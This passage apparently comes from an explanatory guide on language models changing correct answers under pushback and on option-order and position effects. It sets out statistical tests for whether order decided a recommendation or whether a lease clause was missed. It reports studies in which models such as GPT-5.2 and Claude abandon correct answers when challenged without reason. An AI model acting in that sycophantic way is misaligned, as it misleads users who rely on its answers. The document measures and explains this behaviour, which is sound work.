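GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% when told it was wrong. Neither challenge gave a reason to doubt the answer. Saadat and Nemzer didn't repeat the questions without a challenge, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain why Claude dropped ten times as many correct answers when told it was wrong as when asked whether it was sure.

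Other experiments give lower rates. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and reversed 13 to 27.5% of their initially correct judgments when given false counterclaims. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept only 57 to 69% of its correct answers to answerable questions, depending on how the user challenged them. Repeated challenges lower accuracy further. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% over nine rounds of "You are wrong".

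The most useful experiment for testing the complaint about option order is in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in either order, then pushed back on its answers without giving an argument. Llama-3.1-8B still changed 38.6% of these answers and Mistral-7B changed 10.7%, although swapping the options had made no difference.

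Suppose again that 20% of answers depend on order. Even if Llama retracted all of these, it would also retract 38.6% of the other 80%, or about 31 answers in 100. Only 20 of the 51 retracted answers would depend on order, so a retraction would raise the probability that an answer depended on order from 20% to 39%.

Some of the newest models rarely give way, even under heavy pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as tutors on engineering problems about trusses. A simulated student presented correct work and insisted that it was wrong, citing friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key. On problems the models had solved themselves, their rates of rejecting the correct work ranged from 1.6% to 50%. The work was the student's, so rejecting it isn't quite a retraction, and the study didn't measure how often the models would reject correct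 work when asked a neutral question.

None of these experiments used a complaint about order. Telling a model that it chose an option because of the option's position may affect it more or less than telling it that it is wrong. A retraction from Gemini 3 Pro would be stronger evidence than one from GPT-5.2. A refusal to retract is also weak evidence, because a model that consistently favours the first plan in the original list may keep defending that plan.

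### Testing a choice among options

The documentation of Jev, one of the commercial decision models in Huang and colleagues' study, advises users to reorder the options and check that the answer stays the same. That is the right idea, but a changed answer after one reordering could be chance. The test also needs repeats in the original order:

1. Start a new conversation for every run, with the same model, settings and wording as before, and with any memory feature off. Leave out the earlier answer and the complaint.
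2. Ask the question ten times with the plans in their original order.
3. Ask it ten more times with the plans in other orders. If the plans have letters, move the descriptions and leave the letters where they are.
4. Each time, write down which plan the model recommends, rather than its letter.

Rotating the list is the simplest way to reorder it, and with four plans the three other rotations are enough for a quick check. Random shuffles are better for the full test because rotation leaves most plans next to the same neighbours, and a plan's neighbours can also influence the answer.

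Suppose the assistant originally recommended the first plan, and the test gives these results:

| | Same plan recommended | Another plan recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 9 | 1 |
| Other orders | 3 | 7 |

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. The assistant recommended the plan in 12 of the 20 runs. If order has no effect, those 12 runs are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20. There are 184,756 ways to pick which ten runs used the original order, and the test counts those that would split the recommendations at least as unevenly as 9 to 3, in either direction:

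$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{12}{9}\binom{8}{1} + \binom{12}{10}\binom{8}{0}\right]}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{3{,}652}{184{,}756} \approx 0.02.$$

A difference this large would therefore occur by chance about one time in fifty. That is good evidence that order affects this recommendation, but it doesn't mean the complaint has a 98% chance of being right, because that probability also depends on how likely an order effect was before the test.

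The counts also give an estimate of how likely it is that order caused the one answer the family received. If the assistant recommends the plan 90% of the time in the original order and 30% of the time in other orders, then at most 30 of every 90 recommendations made in the original order would also have been made in another order. Order was responsible for at least two-thirds of them. Ten runs of each kind give only rough percentages, so the true share could be considerably lower or higher.

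The family can also check whether the plan won because it was first by looking at where the recommended plan stood in each of the ten reordered lists. If the assistant named the first plan in eight of the ten, the complaint is right about the place as well, since an assistant unaffected by order would do that less than one time in a thousand. If it named the first plan in four of the ten, that would not be unusual, and something else about the original order must have helped the plan.

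The possible results suggest different conclusions:

| Repeats in the original order | Other orders | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the first plan | Nearly always the same plan | Order did not decide the answer |
| Nearly always the first plan | Mostly whichever plan comes first | The complaint is right |
| Nearly always the first plan | Different plans, with no favoured place | Order decided the answer, but for another reason, such as which plans were neighbours |
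| Different plans | Different plans, about as often | The assistant has no clear favourite, and chance may have decided |
| Rarely the first plan | Mostly that same plan | The original answer was a lucky draw, and being first counted against the plan |

A model can choose the same wrong option in every order, as Ok and colleagues found, so none of these results shows that the recommended plan is good. The family still has to check the premiums, the limits on their costs and whether their doctors accept the plan.

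Fewer runs can be enough if the results are extreme. With four runs of each kind, a plan that wins all four in the original order and none in the others gives a p-value of 0.03. With three of each, the p-value can't go below 0.1. A small test is much worse at ruling out an effect. If the plan wins nine out of ten runs in the original order and seven out of ten in the others, the p-value is 0.58, but order might still matter. Reliably detecting a true difference between 90% and 70% would take sixty or more runs of each kind.

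### Testing an ignored passage

With the lease, the first thing to check is whether page thirty-one reached the model. Some products cut off text that is too long (truncation), and others search the document and pass on only parts of it. If the product lists the passages it used, that list is the best evidence. Asking the assistant to quote the clause is less reliable, because the search may find a page for the new question that it missed for the original one.

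A page can also arrive with part of its content missing. Chauhan found that the software that extracts text from scientific papers often lost the equations, so no reader of the extracted text could have answered questions about how they looked. A scanned or badly formatted lease could lose a clause in the same way.

If the clause did reach the assistant, the user can give it only that clause and the question, several times, each in a new conversation. If the assistant still gets it wrong, the clause's place in the lease can't be the whole explanation. If it gets it right, the user can move the clause to the start of the full lease, then to the end, and compare the answers with those from repeated tries with the original lease.

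Rotating the whole document is safer than moving one clause out of its section, which could change what the clause means. If the clause is on page 31 of 60, putting pages 31 to 60 before pages 1 to 30 brings it close to the start, and putting pages 32 to 60 before pages 1 to 31 brings it close to the end. The length stays the same, and most clauses keep the same text around them. The question should stay where it was, since moving it can also affect the answer. If the assistant answers correctly in one of ten runs with the original order and eight of ten with the clause near the start, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005.

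| Did the clause reach the model? | Clause alone | Full lease, clause moved | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, the text stops before page 31 | Right | Right if the clause now comes before the cut | Truncation |
| No, the product passed on other pages | Right | Still depends on the search | A failed search step |
| Only partly, with words missing | Right once the user types in the text | Wrong while the words are missing | A failure to extract the text |
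| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | The model misreads the clause, wherever it stands |
| Yes | Right | Right near the ends, wrong in the original place | Position decided, and the complaint is right |
| Yes | Right | Wrong everywhere | The length of the lease or its other clauses caused the error |
| Yes | Right | Right everywhere, including repeats of the original | The first answer was probably a chance error |
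| Yes | Does not settle the question | Same answer as before, for a sound reason | The model rightly judged the clause irrelevant |

If truncation removed the clause, its position did matter, because an earlier clause would have reached the model. The complaint that the model ignored the clause is still wrong, because the model never received it. Moving the clause to the start would fix the answer whether the cause was truncation or a position effect, so the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the clause was in the input the model received.

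An answer can also look wrong when another part of the lease overrides the clause. Suppose page thirty-one lets the tenant leave early, but an amendment on page fifty-two withdraws that right. The assistant would answer yes if given only the clause and no if given the whole lease, wherever the clause appeared. To distinguish this case from an error caused by length, one can give the assistant only the clause and the amendment. If it still answers no, it was right to set the clause aside.

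An assistant can give the right answer and cite the wrong evidence or none, so the lack of a reference to page thirty-one doesn't prove an error either. Chauhan had a model check 41 multiple-choice answers against the pages they cited. Of the 16 answers that those pages didn't support, 15 were correct, compared with 22 of the 25 that had support.

### What a model should reply

A model that can start fresh runs of the question, for example through a tool, should carry out the test and report the counts. Reconsidering the plans in the same conversation isn't a fresh run, because the earlier answer and the complaint are now part of the model's input. A good reply might be: "With your original order, I recommended the first plan in nine of ten fresh runs. With the plans shuffled, I recommended it in three of ten. The order probably did affect my answer." The model should then say which plan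 it recommended most often in the shuffled runs and compare the leading plans on what matters to the family.

If the test finds no effect, the model should report that too, along with the number of runs. If it apologises for a bias the test didn't find, it misinforms the user about what went wrong.

Most assistants in an ordinary chat can't rerun the comparison when a user complains that the order of the plans affected the recommendation. An assistant could honestly reply, "That's possible. Models sometimes change their answers when the options are in a different order, and I can't tell from here whether that happened." It should also give reasons that the user can check, such as the plan's yearly limit on costs, and suggest asking again in a new conversation with the plans in another order. It shouldn't claim to know that order had no effect, or change its recommendation unless the comparison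 itself gives a reason to.

In the lease example, the model can do more without a rerun because the user has said where to look. It can find page thirty-one, quote the clause and explain how it affects the answer. If the original answer was wrong, the model should correct it at once, whatever caused the error. If the page isn't in its input, it should tell the user and request the text.

### Should the complaint alone lower the model's confidence?

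A complaint should arguably make an assistant less confident in its recommendation, because users probably complain more often about bad recommendations than about good ones, and they often know things that the model doesn't. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's recommendations are bad, and that users complain about 30% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 recommendations, users would complain about six bad ones and eight good ones, so a complaint raises the probability that a recommendation is bad from 20% to 43%.

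But this argument supports doubt about the plan, and hardly any doubt about what caused the model to recommend it. A user can see that the recommended plan came first but can't see whether its position decided the answer. If users disliked the recommendation equally in both cases, they would presumably make this complaint about as often whether or not the order had decided it.

The general evidence about order effects doesn't become stronger when a user mentions it. If reordering changes 20% of answers like this one, the model's confidence should have reflected that from the start. It often doesn't, since models can give a high probability to choices that a shuffle would change. That is a good reason to lower the model's confidence by the same amount whether or not a user complains.

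The complaint that the recommended plan was listed first is a reason to check the recommendation, and the check may well confirm it. The complaint doesn't make any other plan more attractive. The model would have a reason to recommend another plan if the user said that the family's doctor doesn't accept the first one.

Models seem to be too confident in their first answer and then to overreact when someone contradicts it, according to work by Kumaran and colleagues (2025) cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The overreaction may come from a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains, rather than from trying to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment on four recent models in which a user and an outside source each back a different wrong option. If the outside source can also lead a model to drop a correct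 answer, this general tendency explains at least part of the apparent deference to users.

Updating on a claim in the prompt is often sensible, since users supply facts the model lacks. But the question "Are you sure?" contains almost no new information, and it still made GPT-5.2 drop 72 of its 133 correct answers. A model that responded the same way to complaints about order would abandon many good recommendations, including ones it would have made regardless of order.
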